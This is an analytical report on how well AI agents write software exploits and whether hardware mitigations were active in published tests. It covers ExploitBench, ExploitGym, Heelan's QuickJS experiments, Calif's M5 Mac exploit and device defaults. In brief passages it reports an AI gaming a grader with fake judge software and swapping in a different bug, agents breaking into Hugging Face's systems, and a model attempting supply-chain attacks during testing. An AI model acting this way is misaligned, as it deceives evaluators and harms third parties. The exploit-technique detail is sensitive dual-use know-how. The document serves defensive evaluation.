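ExploitBench removes one advantage that a test target can give an agent, a predictable memory layout. Its grader runs each exploit three times, with a different layout each time, and gives credit only if every run succeeds. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses, and none received credit. However, an agent can submit as often as it likes, with no penalty for failed attempts.

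With V8's heap sandbox on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 of 185 bugs in ExploitGym and 18 of 41 in ExploitBench. The choice of bugs probably explains much of the gap. Many of ExploitGym's V8 bugs came from automated testing, which often finds crashes that are of little use to an attacker. ExploitBench also gives agents three attempts and the patch, which ExploitGym withholds.

### ExploitBench scores since May

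On the 18 May 2026 leaderboard, reproduced in the blog post *ExploitBench* (2026), Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 steps with automated coaching and 9.55 without. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's own coding tool, averaged 5.51. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41 bugs, and GPT-5.5 on 2.

In the paper, GPT-5.5 built a primitive outside V8's sandbox on at most 2 of the 41 bugs in any version of the test. It built primitives inside the sandbox on 13 to 22 bugs. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, writes instead that the model bypassed the sandbox for around half of the vulnerabilities, and may have confused the two stages.

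Newer models score far higher in their developers' own tests. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 78%, and Penligent reports OpenAI's figures of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the May averages. Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard averages the steps reached over all attempts. OpenAI combines the steps from five attempts at each bug and gives full marks if any attempt runs code. Astra's 100% therefore means it ran its own code at least once on every target.

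Some of those successes may have relied on recall of published bugs. OpenAI describes a task in which Astra couldn't exploit the assigned bug, so it recalled a different published V8 bug and used that. An old V8 build contains many bugs that researchers have since documented, and a model may recall how to exploit several of them.

OpenAI therefore built a private version with 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop from 100% suggests the older bugs were much easier for the model, though the two percentages may not measure the same thing. OpenAI calls the private result a rate of code execution, which could be an average over attempts rather than the best of five. Astra also found two previously unknown bugs during this test and used them in its exploits.

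The private version is better evidence of what Astra can do against new bugs. But using different bugs doesn't change the processor, and OpenAI doesn't mention any hardware mitigations in this test either.

### Later ExploitGym scores leave out the defenses

OpenAI tested Astra on a newer version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks (502 userspace, 181 V8 and 186 kernel). Astra solved 42.4% of them, according to noze. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* reports 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, and 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

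The GPT-5.5 figure is almost twice the model's 13.4% (120 of 898 tasks) in the original paper. Different test conditions probably explain the gap. For Astra, at least, OpenAI limited tokens but not time, so agents could work well past two hours.

In its description of the Astra test, OpenAI doesn't say whether the software defenses were on. This matters because GPT-5.5 had over 80% fewer successes in the original paper when the testers switched them on. If the defenses were off for Astra, its 42.4% is comparable with the 157 successes Mythos Preview had without defenses rather than the 45 it had with them.

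The newer version also keeps the test environment offline throughout, partly to make it harder for agents to break out. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents were running ExploitGym when they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Although the attack succeeded against a real company, it doesn't show that the agents could defeat the hardware mitigations in a phone or PC.

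### CyberGym counts crashes

In CyberGym, an agent gets a description of a known bug and must produce an input that crashes the program. It doesn't have to build a primitive or take control of anything, so a high score shows only that a model can reproduce bugs. That ability is useful to an attacker, but writing an exploit takes much more. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, according to The Executive Brief, about three times its score on ExploitGym.

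Hardware mitigations have little bearing on a test that scores crashes, such as CyberGym. A shadow stack acts only after an attacker has changed a return address, which most crashes don't require. With memory tagging, the processor would stop many programs at the first bad access, and CyberGym would count that crash as a success for the agent even though the defense had worked.

SEC-bench has a similar limit, since neither it nor SEC-bench Pro tests whether the agent can turn an error into an attack. In SEC-bench's main test, the agent succeeds if its input makes a sanitizer report an error. SEC-bench Pro, which OpenAI also uses, is a version with 183 bugs in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine.

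### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute disclose

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) is fairly clear about software defenses, explaining that V8's sandbox was on in ExploitBench and that the defenses were off in the main ExploitGym test. It gives Mythos Preview's 157 successes with the defenses off (226 counting exploits of other bugs) but omits the 45 with the defenses on.

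Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview can build "full end-to-end exploits on the world's most widely-used software". The benchmark results support a narrower claim. The model ran code in V8 but didn't have to escape Chrome's process sandbox, and it exploited three Linux kernel bugs with the listed defenses on. Anthropic also cites as evidence earlier tests in which the model found new bugs and built exploits for them. The post mentions no hardware mitigation.

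Cheng and colleagues also describe an unusually reliable exploit by Mythos Preview for a V8 bug. It worked almost every time, while the known exploits for that bug worked only some of the time. It used an approach that Lee and another expert had considered and dismissed as too complex. Such reliability would matter on a phone, where failed attempts can seriously set back an attacker. It would help less against randomly chosen memory tags, because a bad access can fail the check however carefully the attacker has arranged memory.

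OpenAI discloses less about the tests that matter most to its rating of Astra. In September 2026 the company rated the model "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. That level requires, for example, that a model can find and exploit unknown bugs in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

Part of the evidence came from tests that experts ran against what OpenAI calls a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown bugs in both. It built one exploit chain that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file, and another that gave an ordinary user root access.

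These results go further than ExploitBench because the browser attack included escaping the sandbox. But *Path to Astra* omits the product names and versions, the processor type and whether the target was a physical machine. "Hardened" could mean a Linux PC without a shadow stack or a Mac with memory tagging, and success against the Mac would be far stronger evidence. OpenAI has a reason to withhold product names while vendors fix the bugs, but it could publish the processor type and the list of active mitigations without revealing much about them.

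OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has the same gap. It contains 22 challenges based on software like that in the company's own systems. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1. OpenAI does not name the affected software because all but one of the bugs were not public.

The security firm Irregular also tested Astra for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted bugs. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. A test like this could include working hardware mitigations, but its scores are evidence about them only if Irregular identifies the devices and their settings.

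The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra. OpenAI mentions long simulated cyberattacks when describing the institute's work on monitoring the model, but not the processors or defenses involved. These details wouldn't matter for some simulated attacks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* is about attempts to attack the people who maintain software that others install. An attacker who gets malicious code into a trusted package doesn't need to corrupt memory, so pointer authentication, memory tagging and shadow stacks don't prevent the attack.

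### FreeBSD and a hardened Linux kernel

The operating system can matter as much as the processor. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) discuss an AI model that reportedly exploited FreeBSD without human help. They argue that FreeBSD was a relatively easy target because it has no stack canaries or kernel address randomization by default. Without those defenses, an attacker with a working memory corruption primitive needs little else to exploit the system.

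A FreeBSD machine with those defaults is still a real target, so the result overstates capability only if readers apply it to better-defended systems. Kernel exploits on Linux, Windows and iOS normally have to get past address randomization before they face any of the newer hardware mitigations.

Bajaj and colleagues had a harder time with Linux. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and automated testing to find a race condition in the kernel's networking code that could make the kernel free the same block of memory twice. The agent worked out the cause of the crash in several hours without manual help. But one of the kernel's software checks detected the second free and killed the process before the agent could exploit the bug.

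The agent spent two days trying to get around this check and failed. A human expert then saw that an unrelated networking feature could delay the second free, which gave the exploit enough time to work. The agent also tried to refill the freed memory with the wrong kinds of data until the researchers explained how the kernel had arranged that memory. The agent then completed the exploit and ran its own code in the kernel. The work won a $10,000 bounty from Google's kernelCTF program, which also supplied some of ExploitGym's tasks.

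The kernel had address randomization and extra checks in its memory allocator. It also had SMEP and SMAP, two processor features that stop the kernel from mistakenly running code or reading data in an ordinary program's memory. Both have been common on PCs for years, so a Linux virtual machine can test an agent against some hardware defenses. SMEP and SMAP don't detect a corrupted return address, which shadow stacks can catch, or a bad access within kernel memory, which memory tagging can catch.

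GPT-5.5 solved eight kernel tasks on its own with ExploitGym's defenses on, so human expertise isn't necessary for every model and bug. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex bugs in a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps. That may be true of Opus 4.6, which solved one ExploitGym kernel task with the defenses off and none with them on. But their conclusion rests on one difficult exploit with an older model, which is weak evidence about what newer models need. Their result also isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's, because the bugs and kernel settings differ.

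The same researchers also used agents to look for bugs in systems that ExploitGym and ExploitBench leave out, including Windows drivers, device firmware and XNU, the kernel in Apple's products. They didn't try to build exploits for these systems. They checked the XNU bugs on a kernel with a sanitizer and analyzed the Windows drivers without running them.

Results of this kind carry over to real devices more easily. One of the XNU bugs, an overflow that any ordinary program could trigger, was in macOS from September 2023 to March 2026. The faulty code was the same on every Mac with an affected version, whether or not its processor had memory tagging. An agent could find the bug without a Mac that had tagging, but only a test with tagging active could show whether the agent could also exploit it on such a Mac.

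## How has AI fared where the hardware mitigations were active?

AI agents have exploited a small JavaScript engine despite a shadow stack, with no human help. The hardest case cost about $150. An AI model also helped human experts take over a real Mac with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) active. So some bugs remain exploitable when hardware mitigations are on. These cases cover too few bugs to show what share of bugs this applies to, and the Mac exploit was reported without a count of failed attempts.

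### QuickJS behind stronger and stronger defenses

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) built agents on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had them try to exploit the same bug as he added defenses one at a time. The bug was a use-after-free in QuickJS, a JavaScript engine of about 74,000 lines of code. Another of Heelan's agents had found it, and no exploit for it was public, so the models couldn't have learned one in training.

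Each agent started with a bug report and a short script that triggered the bug, and worked in a Linux container with ordinary debugging tools. Heelan gave the agents no advice on getting past any defense. He usually ran ten agents per model at each level and let each one use up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

At most levels, the agent had to make QuickJS start a shell, a program that runs the commands it receives. A checking script then used the shell to open a network connection. QuickJS can't open one itself, so an agent needed a working exploit to pass. In a different task, where Opus 4.5 judged part of the result, GPT-5.2 tried to cheat by installing a fake version of the judge's software that always reported success.

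Address randomization and non-executable memory were on at every level, and each level kept the defenses of the previous one. The results come from the technical write-up Heelan published with his post.

| Defense added | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | What the agents changed to take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Solved | Solved | The table of addresses that QuickJS uses to call library functions, among other targets |
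| Read-only table of library functions | Solved | Solved | Other function pointers |
| Compiler check on indirect calls in QuickJS | Solved | Solved | Return addresses, or function pointers in the C library |
| Shadow stack | Solved | Solved | Function pointers in the C library or in QuickJS |
| Sandbox, with file and system functions removed from QuickJS | Not tried | Solved in 1 run of 4 | Several function pointers in the C library |

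The shadow stack blocked one technique, but Opus 4.5 still solved the level. At the previous level, it consistently overwrote return addresses to start a return-oriented chain. With the shadow stack on, it redirected a function pointer instead. A level counts as solved even if only some of the runs succeeded, so the table can't show whether the shadow stack made success less frequent.

The agents had alternatives because they had turned the bug into the ability to read and change QuickJS's memory at will. The compiler check covered only QuickJS, not the C library, which stores pointers to functions that it calls when a program exits. The library scrambles these pointers with a secret value, but it keeps that value in the program's own memory, where the agents could read it.

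Indirect branch tracking probably wouldn't have helped much, because these agents called whole functions.

### The hardest level

Heelan designed the last level without knowing whether it could be solved. The agent had to write a specified text to a specified file, which takes several function calls in a row. Attackers usually chain these calls with return-oriented programming, which the shadow stack blocks. The sandbox also prevented QuickJS from starting a shell to write the file.

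GPT-5.2 got the C library to make seven calls in sequence as QuickJS exited. This took just over three hours and 50 million tokens, or about $50. Heelan was running four agents at once, so the total cost was closer to $150. He stopped the experiment when one agent succeeded, and the other three might have succeeded with more time, so 1 in 4 isn't a proper success rate.

According to Heelan's post, Opus 4.5 solved all but two of the scenarios. One of the two was this level, which he never gave it because it had struggled with similar tasks. It failed the other in ten runs, but that task had no shadow stack. It was difficult because the exploit had to work without knowledge of the exact builds of QuickJS and the C library. The experiment therefore has no case in which a shadow stack kept either model from solving a task.

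In another task without a shadow stack, the agents had to make QuickJS receive a file from a server and save it. GPT-5.2 finished in 9 minutes and Opus 4.5 in 26, and both went back to return-oriented chains. A shadow stack would have stopped those exploits, even though both models had already exploited the same bug with one enabled.

If a test target lacks a shadow stack, a tester could rerun the agent's finished exploits with one enabled and count how many fail. That count would exaggerate how much a shadow stack limits the agent, because an agent that knows about the defense can choose another technique from the start.

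Heelan cautions that QuickJS has roughly a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is simpler by at least as much. He also notes that the agents found no new flaws in shadow stacks or the other defenses. They used known gaps, as human exploit writers normally do.

### Did the shadow stack run on a real processor?

The shadow stack in Heelan's test probably ran on a real processor that supports it, although his account doesn't confirm this. He calls the shadow stack "hardware-enforced" and identifies it as Intel's, but he doesn't name the processor. Shadow stacks on Linux normally need a chip that supports them, though Intel's Software Development Emulator could have imitated one.

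The difference between emulated and real hardware matters less for a shadow stack than it would for memory tagging, because a shadow stack has no secret that a timing leak could reveal. An accurate emulation should therefore stop the same exploits as a real chip.

A more serious possibility is that the QuickJS process had no active shadow stack, since the C library on Linux doesn't request one by default. Opus 4.5's change of technique suggests that the protection was working, but an agent might also avoid return addresses just because it expects a shadow stack. heise online's *AI and Security* points out that Heelan documented exactly what he did and released his prompts and tools. Anyone with a recent Intel PC could repeat the experiment and check whether the process has an active shadow stack.

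### The same bug under memory tagging or pointer authentication

Memory tagging would probably have hindered the agents far more than the shadow stack did, because it can stop a use-after-free at the bad access. The exploit that Heelan explains in most detail uses the bug three times, twice to leak an address and once to change a pointer. If the tags were random and the agent didn't know them, all three uses would pass the tag checks about 1 time in 4,096.

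If the target resets in 30 seconds, an agent would still have an even chance of succeeding within about 2,800 attempts, or roughly a day. It might also find a way to use the bug fewer times.

Heelan argues that exploit writing suits AI because an agent can search for a solution offline and use it later. This works well against a shadow stack, which behaves the same way on every run. Randomly chosen memory tags differ on each run, so a finished exploit still has to find or guess them on the victim's device.

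The effect of pointer authentication would have depended on the software. On an Arm Linux system built with the usual compiler option, it would have blocked much the same technique that the shadow stack blocks and left the C library's function pointers unprotected. Against Apple's system software, which also signs function pointers, the agents would have needed either another signed pointer to swap in or a data-only attack.

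### An AI-written exploit with CET off and on

Intel tested a shadow stack more directly, using one exploit on one physical machine. The exploit, which Calif had produced with Claude Opus 4.6, attacks the kernel of FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. It overflows a buffer on the kernel's stack, takes control through a return-oriented chain, and opens a root shell over the network.

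Intel first had to write trial patches so that the FreeBSD kernel could use a shadow stack. The patches rely on FRED, a newer processor feature that makes shadow stacks in a kernel easier to support. Intel applied them to a vulnerable version of FreeBSD and adjusted the exploit's addresses to match. Mhassni reports that the exploit worked on a Core Ultra Series 3 processor when Intel turned CET off at startup. With CET on, the processor detected the first corrupted return address and the kernel halted.

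Intel changed only that setting between the two runs, so CET almost certainly caused the difference. FreeBSD's kernel didn't normally check return addresses, so Opus 4.6's exploit didn't need to avoid corrupting them. Mhassni doesn't report asking an agent for a new exploit against the hardened kernel. The test shows that a shadow stack breaks this exploit, but not that it protects FreeBSD against an agent that designs its exploit around the shadow stack.

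Heelan's agents found another route when they could no longer use return addresses, but the FreeBSD bug may offer fewer options. In QuickJS, the agents could change almost any memory. The FreeBSD bug is a stack overflow, which initially reaches only what is stored just past the buffer, and the return address is the most useful target there. Without it, an agent would have to find other data within reach that gave it some control. A shadow stack may therefore stop many attacks that start from a bug with such limited access to memory, but few that start from a bug with broad access.

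Intel sells the processor and chose the example, which is reason for some caution, though the result itself is unsurprising.

### What Anthropic's research says about shadow stacks

Mhassni also cites Anthropic's research in support of shadow stacks. That paper, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), recommends them but doesn't test them. Its conclusion suggests safer programming languages and defenses that "retire whole exploit classes at once", such as hardware shadow stacks.

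A shadow stack nearly eliminates return-oriented programming, but the agents in Heelan's experiment switched to another class of technique within the same token budget. Blocking one class helps most when the attacker can't exploit the bug with another.

Xiao and colleagues studied the use of AI models to turn security patches into exploits. Attackers can use a patch to find the bug it fixes, then exploit that bug on devices that haven't installed the patch. The researchers gave models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, with three attempts at each. For Windows, the models had no source code and worked from the compiled files from before and after each patch.

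| Windows kernel bugs, out of 21 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed the system through the bug | 18 | 15 |
| Gained full control from an ordinary account | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. It also ran its own code through 8 of the 18 Firefox bugs, though only in a standalone version of the engine, not the whole browser. On Windows, Opus 4.8 found the kernel's location in memory in several attempts and could read and write there at will, but it couldn't use this access to take control of the machine.

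Windows can use a shadow stack in its kernel, so these eight exploits could have been strong evidence about a hardware mitigation, but Xiao and colleagues don't say whether the shadow stack was on. The target was a virtual machine running Windows Server 2025. When Jullian and Aulnette (2025) studied the Windows kernel's shadow stack, they used a physical PC whose processor had CET and met the feature's virtualization requirements. A hypervisor would have to make CET and the required virtualization features available to the virtual machine.

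Even an active shadow stack might not have stopped the exploits. The test required a program to go from an ordinary account to SYSTEM, the most powerful account in Windows. An attacker who can write to kernel memory may be able to do that with a data-only attack that changes the record of the program's privileges. Xiao and colleagues don't describe the techniques that Mythos Preview used.

They also set up the virtual machine to crash as soon as a memory bug was triggered. This helps an agent confirm that it has reached the bug, but it could also stop an exploit at the same point as memory tagging would. The post doesn't say whether the setting stayed on while Mythos Preview wrote its exploits. If it did, the eight successes are more impressive than they look.

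### A real Mac with MIE active

Most of these doubts about the target don't apply to Calif's exploit for the M5 Mac, which targeted a physical machine running macOS 26.4.1 with MIE active in the kernel. The exploit starts from a program run by an ordinary user and ends with a root shell. When Calif announced it in May 2026, the company said it was, to its knowledge, the first public macOS kernel exploit on hardware with MIE.

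The work took less than a week. According to Calif, Bruce Dang found the bugs on April 25, Dion Blazakis joined the company on April 27, Josh Maine built the tools, and the team had a working exploit by May 1.

The exploit combines two bugs and is data-only, so the memory tags were probably harder to bypass than pointer authentication. Calif held back its explanation until Apple had fixed the bugs, and promised to publish a 55-page report after that.

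Suiche's post about the Kimi K3 run describes the two bugs from Calif's challenge, and the descriptions hint at why the mitigations may not have stopped them. One bug makes the kernel treat an item on its stack as a different type of data. Apple's typed allocators may not have prevented this, because they don't manage the stack. The other bug leaks leftover data from a block of memory, which may not involve any access that a tag check would catch.

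If the exploit needed to reach tagged memory through a forged pointer, a leaked pointer could have supplied the right tag. But Calif didn't say in its announcement whether the exploit learned tags, guessed them or avoided tagged memory.

The result is compatible with Apple's own tests, in which its researchers failed to rebuild older exploit chains on MIE. Those chains depended on particular techniques, whereas Calif could look for bugs that suited a new technique. Calif writes that Apple never meant MIE to be "hacker-proof" and that the right bugs can evade it.

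The attacker also starts from a better position on a Mac than on an iPhone, because Calif's exploit assumes that the attacker can already run a program on the machine. An attacker targeting an iPhone from outside would first need a way in, such as a browser bug, and might then face MIE in a system process before reaching the kernel.

### How much of the Mac exploit was AI?

Calif writes that Mythos Preview helped identify the bugs and assisted throughout the development of the exploit. In the post's timeline, Calif credits Dang with finding the bugs, but it later writes that Mythos discovered them quickly because they belong to known classes. Both statements can be true if Dang was directing the model, but they don't show how much he had to tell it.

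Calif credits its team more than Mythos Preview for getting past MIE. It says that bypassing such a new defense without human help "can be tricky" and that this is where the team's expertise came in. It doesn't say that the model tried alone and failed. The announcement therefore shows what experts can do with the model but gives little evidence of what the model can do without them.

This division is plausible because MIE doesn't make bugs harder to find. MIE was also less than a year old when Calif's team began, so a model would have had little published work on defeating it to learn from.

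How much the AI sped up the work is also unknown. Calif reports no comparison with a team working without Mythos Preview, and the people involved were experienced. They might have needed a month without it, or only a few more days. Calif also does not report token use or cost.

### Successes without a count of failures

Calif describes one working exploit but not the attempts behind it. The company had been exploring how AI could help write exploits that work under memory tagging, and it calls this attack path an accidental discovery. Without knowing how many bugs the team examined, readers can't judge how strong a defense MIE is. It would look strong if the team had examined 50 kernel bugs before finding two that worked, but much weaker if these were the first two it examined.

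Selective publication makes the problem worse, because a team that fails to beat MIE usually has nothing to publish. Suiche's report that Kimi K3 didn't reach root is only a partial exception, because memory tagging may not have been active in its virtual machine.

Calif showed a video of the exploit and reported the bugs to Apple in person, so there is little reason to think the exploit is invented. But because the technical report has been withheld, outsiders can't judge whether the method would work with many other bugs or only with this unusual pair. If it depends on these two bugs, it would stop working once Apple fixed them, but a general method would weaken MIE on every device that has it.

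Benchmarks count failures, but the main ExploitGym results come from targets with the defenses off, as Cheng and colleagues note. Xiao and colleagues counted failures on Windows without stating which hardware mitigations were active. Heelan counted failures and stated which mitigations were active, but only for a single bug. A rate for one bug can't be used to estimate how many others a shadow stack would make impossible to exploit.

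Heelan asks AI companies and government institutes to test their models on hard, current targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, using unpublished bugs. He wants them to report how many tokens they used and how many exploits they got, even if they got none. If they also named the processor and ran each test with its mitigations off and on, readers could see how much the mitigations reduced the agents' success.

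## Which phones and PCs in use have these mitigations switched on?

iPhones from the iPhone 17 onward and Macs with an M5 or later chip have pointer authentication and memory tagging on by default in the kernel and in important system processes. Older iPhones and older Apple silicon Macs have only pointer authentication. Google has sold Pixel phones with memory tagging hardware since 2023 but leaves the feature off by default. Fedora likewise leaves shadow stacks off by default on PCs. Nobody seems to have published a count of the devices on which any of these mitigations is active.

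The table shows default settings. "Opt-in" means that an app's developer has to turn the mitigation on.

| Platform and mitigation | First chip | Kernel | System processes | Browser | Other apps | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, pointer authentication | A12 (2018) | On | On | On in Safari | Opt-in | September 2026 |
| iPhone, MIE | A19 (2025) | On | On in over 70 | Probably on in Safari | Opt-in | September 2026 |
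| Mac, pointer authentication | M1 (2020) | On | On | On in Safari | Opt-in | September 2026 |
| Mac, MIE | M5 (2025) | On | On in some | Probably on in Safari | Opt-in | September 2026 |
| Android, pointer authentication | Varies by chipmaker | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
| Pixel with Google's Android, memory tagging | Tensor G3 (2023) | Off | Off | Off | Off | August 2026 |
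| Pixel with GrapheneOS, memory tagging | Tensor G3 (2023) | On | On in nearly all | Unconfirmed | On in some; the user can add others | August 2026 |
| Windows PC, shadow stack | Intel 11th generation, AMD Zen 3 | Supported; default unconfirmed | Supported; default unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Supported; default unconfirmed | July 2026 |
| Fedora PC, shadow stack | Intel 11th generation, AMD Zen 3 | Not supported | Off | Off | Off | July 2026 |
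| Linux PC, indirect branch tracking | Intel 11th generation | Supported; default unconfirmed | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | July 2026 |

### iPhones and Macs

Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* lists the iPhone 11 as the oldest iPhone that can run that version. The iPhone 11 has an A13 chip, one generation newer than the first chip with pointer authentication. Every iPhone on iOS 26.4 therefore has pointer authentication active in its system software and built-in apps. Among Macs, only those with Apple's own chips have it.

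Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is always on in supported devices. But most iPhones in use probably still lack it, because the first iPhones with MIE went on sale in September 2025 and people often keep a phone for several years.

The iOS version doesn't show whether a phone has MIE, because the same version runs on phones with and without it. ElcomSoft, which sells software for extracting data from phones, reports in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that an exploit failed on a device with MIE but worked on other devices with the same iOS version. MIE shut down ElcomSoft's app as soon as the app tried to apply the exploit.

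ElcomSoft's account is more credible because the company had a commercial reason to want the exploit to work. The account covers only one exploit, and a redesigned one might succeed. Still, an AI agent's exploit for an iPhone 16 could fail in the same way on an iPhone 17 with the same bug.

### Apps from other developers

According to Apple's *Enabling enhanced security for your app*, developers outside Apple have to turn these protections on for their apps, using a set of options called Enhanced Security in Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. Memory tagging is a further option within that set.

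Turning on memory tagging also turns on "soft mode", in which a failed tag check produces a crash report but doesn't stop the app. Unless the developer turns soft mode off, an exploit can continue after a failed check. Before iOS 26.4, apps could use memory tagging only in soft mode, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Expands RCS Encryption and Memory Protections in iOS 26.4*.

That limit may explain a developer's complaint on Apple's forum, *Hardware Memory Tag (MIE) enforcement outside of debugger*. The developer built an app with memory tagging in Xcode 26.2 and ran it on an iPhone 17 Pro. The app's pointers had different tags, but the phone caught bad accesses only when a debugging option was on. Turning soft mode off made no difference. This is a single report, but it shows why tags in pointers don't prove that the processor is enforcing them.

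Even an app with full enforcement can have gaps. In Apple's *Adopt Memory Integrity Enforcement and Pointer Authentication*, a talk for developers, Apple's engineers describe three:

- Code that uses its own memory allocator instead of Apple's gets neither tagging nor separation by type, unless the developer adds them.
- Some apps keep a pool of used objects and recycle them without returning the memory to the allocator. The tag then stays the same, so an old pointer to a recycled object still passes the check.
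- Some apps request all their memory through one function of their own. Apple's allocator then can't tell the types of data apart.

An app can use pointer authentication only after every library built into it supports the feature. LLVM describes arm64e, the set of conventions that apps must follow to use pointer authentication on Apple's systems, as "not yet fully stable", but Apple's engineers now tell developers that arm64e is stable enough to adopt. The number of apps that have adopted it is unknown.

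### Pixels and other Android phones

A Pixel 8 owner has to unlock a hidden developer menu before they can turn on memory tagging, as Arm's *Enabling MTE on Pixel 8* explains.

Brand (2023), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, explains that memory tagging requires the bootloader, the program that starts the phone, to reserve memory for the tags. Android must then use tagging in its programs. The kernel has a separate setting, according to the Android Open Source Project's *MTE bootloader support*, so an owner can turn on tagging for programs without turning it on for the kernel.

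Google's Android Developers page *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* calls the developer setting experimental and advises against turning it on for normal use because it may make the phone slower or less stable. Brand was somewhat surprised to have no problems on his own Pixel 8, but he wrote only a month after the phone's release. The slowdown from synchronous checks is a plausible reason for Google to leave them off.

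Android owners who think they may be targets can turn on Advanced Protection, a stricter security mode. Since Android 16, this mode has enabled memory tagging for a few processes, according to GrapheneOS's *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards*. Apps the owner installs still don't get memory tagging unless their developers opt in.

GrapheneOS is a security-focused version of Android that owners can install on some Pixels. It uses memory tagging in the kernel and in every standard system process, with temporary exceptions for a few device-specific processes. It also turns tagging on for some installed apps and lets the owner turn it on for the rest. In mid-November 2026, the project recommended the Pixel 8 through the Pixel 10a, according to *Conditions for GrapheneOS support on the Pixel 11* (2026).

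Apple's engineers plainly recommend memory tagging in their talk, although Apple's documentation warns about performance and crashes. GrapheneOS also claims that neither Apple nor Google encourages developers to adopt tagging, which is too harsh on Apple.

Some phones other than Pixels have chips with memory tagging but don't officially support it. PiunikaWeb (2023) reported that MediaTek's Dimensity 9300 had the feature while Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 did not. Qualcomm's later Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 has it, according to GrapheneOS. But Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026) reported that Pixels were still the only Android devices that officially supported it in September 2026.

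Less is known about pointer authentication on Android. Arm made it mandatory in version 8.3 of its architecture. According to XDA Developers, the Pixel 7 has version 8.2 cores, so it probably lacks pointer authentication, and it definitely lacks memory tagging. The Pixel 8's newer cores have both. It is unconfirmed which parts of Android use pointer authentication by default.

### The Pixel 11

A newer phone doesn't always have more protection. When Google launched the Pixel 11 in August 2026, memory tagging didn't work on it, and GrapheneOS at first concluded that Google had removed the hardware support for it. The project later found that the chip had at least minimal support, which Google had disabled in firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware.

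GrapheneOS suspects that Google saved money by removing most of the cache hardware that makes tag checks fast, but Google hadn't answered the project's questions.

Google's December 2026 update enabled hardware support for memory tagging, according to *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (Keverenge, 2026). Operating systems can then use tagging, but Google's version of Android doesn't necessarily do so by default. In a beta of the same update, the firmware supported tagging but Android still had it disabled.

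A tester who used a Pixel 11 in October would therefore have had a physical phone without memory tagging. An emulated target with tagging on would have been harder to exploit in that respect.

### Windows and Linux PCs

Intel has sold PC chips with Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) since 2020 and later added it to server chips. In Windows, Microsoft calls the shadow stack Hardware-enforced Stack Protection.

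Mhassni lists the mitigations Windows supports but doesn't say which are on by default, and the current defaults are unconfirmed. The kernel's shadow stack requires virtualization support as well as a suitable chip. An AI-written exploit that works on a Windows target without a shadow stack might therefore work on many recent PCs or on few.

Ouyang, Xie and colleagues write in *MSTest* that CET was still poorly supported on Linux 6.5 with a 12th-generation Intel chip, years after Intel proposed it. Linux didn't gain shadow stacks for programs until the next version, so programs on those PCs couldn't use the chip's support for them.

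Ouyang and colleagues wrote 227 small tests to check whether a platform's claimed defenses work. They found that Intel's shadow stack protected against return-oriented programming better than Arm's pointer authentication did. For indirect calls, Apple's pointer authentication was much stronger than Intel's indirect branch tracking. These results show how well a platform can protect a newly compiled program, but the programs already on a user's PC may not have the same protection.

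Mhassni warns that add-on Linux kernel modules, such as drivers, built with older tools may need rebuilding before the kernel can use indirect branch tracking. A PC that depends on an old driver may therefore have to run without this tracking.

### Why chip and sales figures give only an upper limit

A count of chips that support a mitigation includes devices where it is switched off. Suppose 70% of a company's Linux PCs have chips with a shadow stack, but 90% of those run Fedora 45 with its default settings, which leave the shadow stack off. At most 7% of the company's Linux PCs can then have an active shadow stack.

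Sales figures can overstate the share even more because they leave out older devices. If every phone sold this year had memory tagging but people kept their phones for four years, only about a quarter of the phones in use would have it, and some of those would have it turned off.

The number of iPhones with chips that support MIE would be close to the number running system software with MIE on, because Apple doesn't let owners turn it off for that software. It would still be a poor guide to whether other apps use MIE.

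The share of iPhones on iOS 26.4 would be a lower limit, rather than an upper limit, on the share with pointer authentication, since some phones that can't run that version, such as the iPhone XS, also have the feature.

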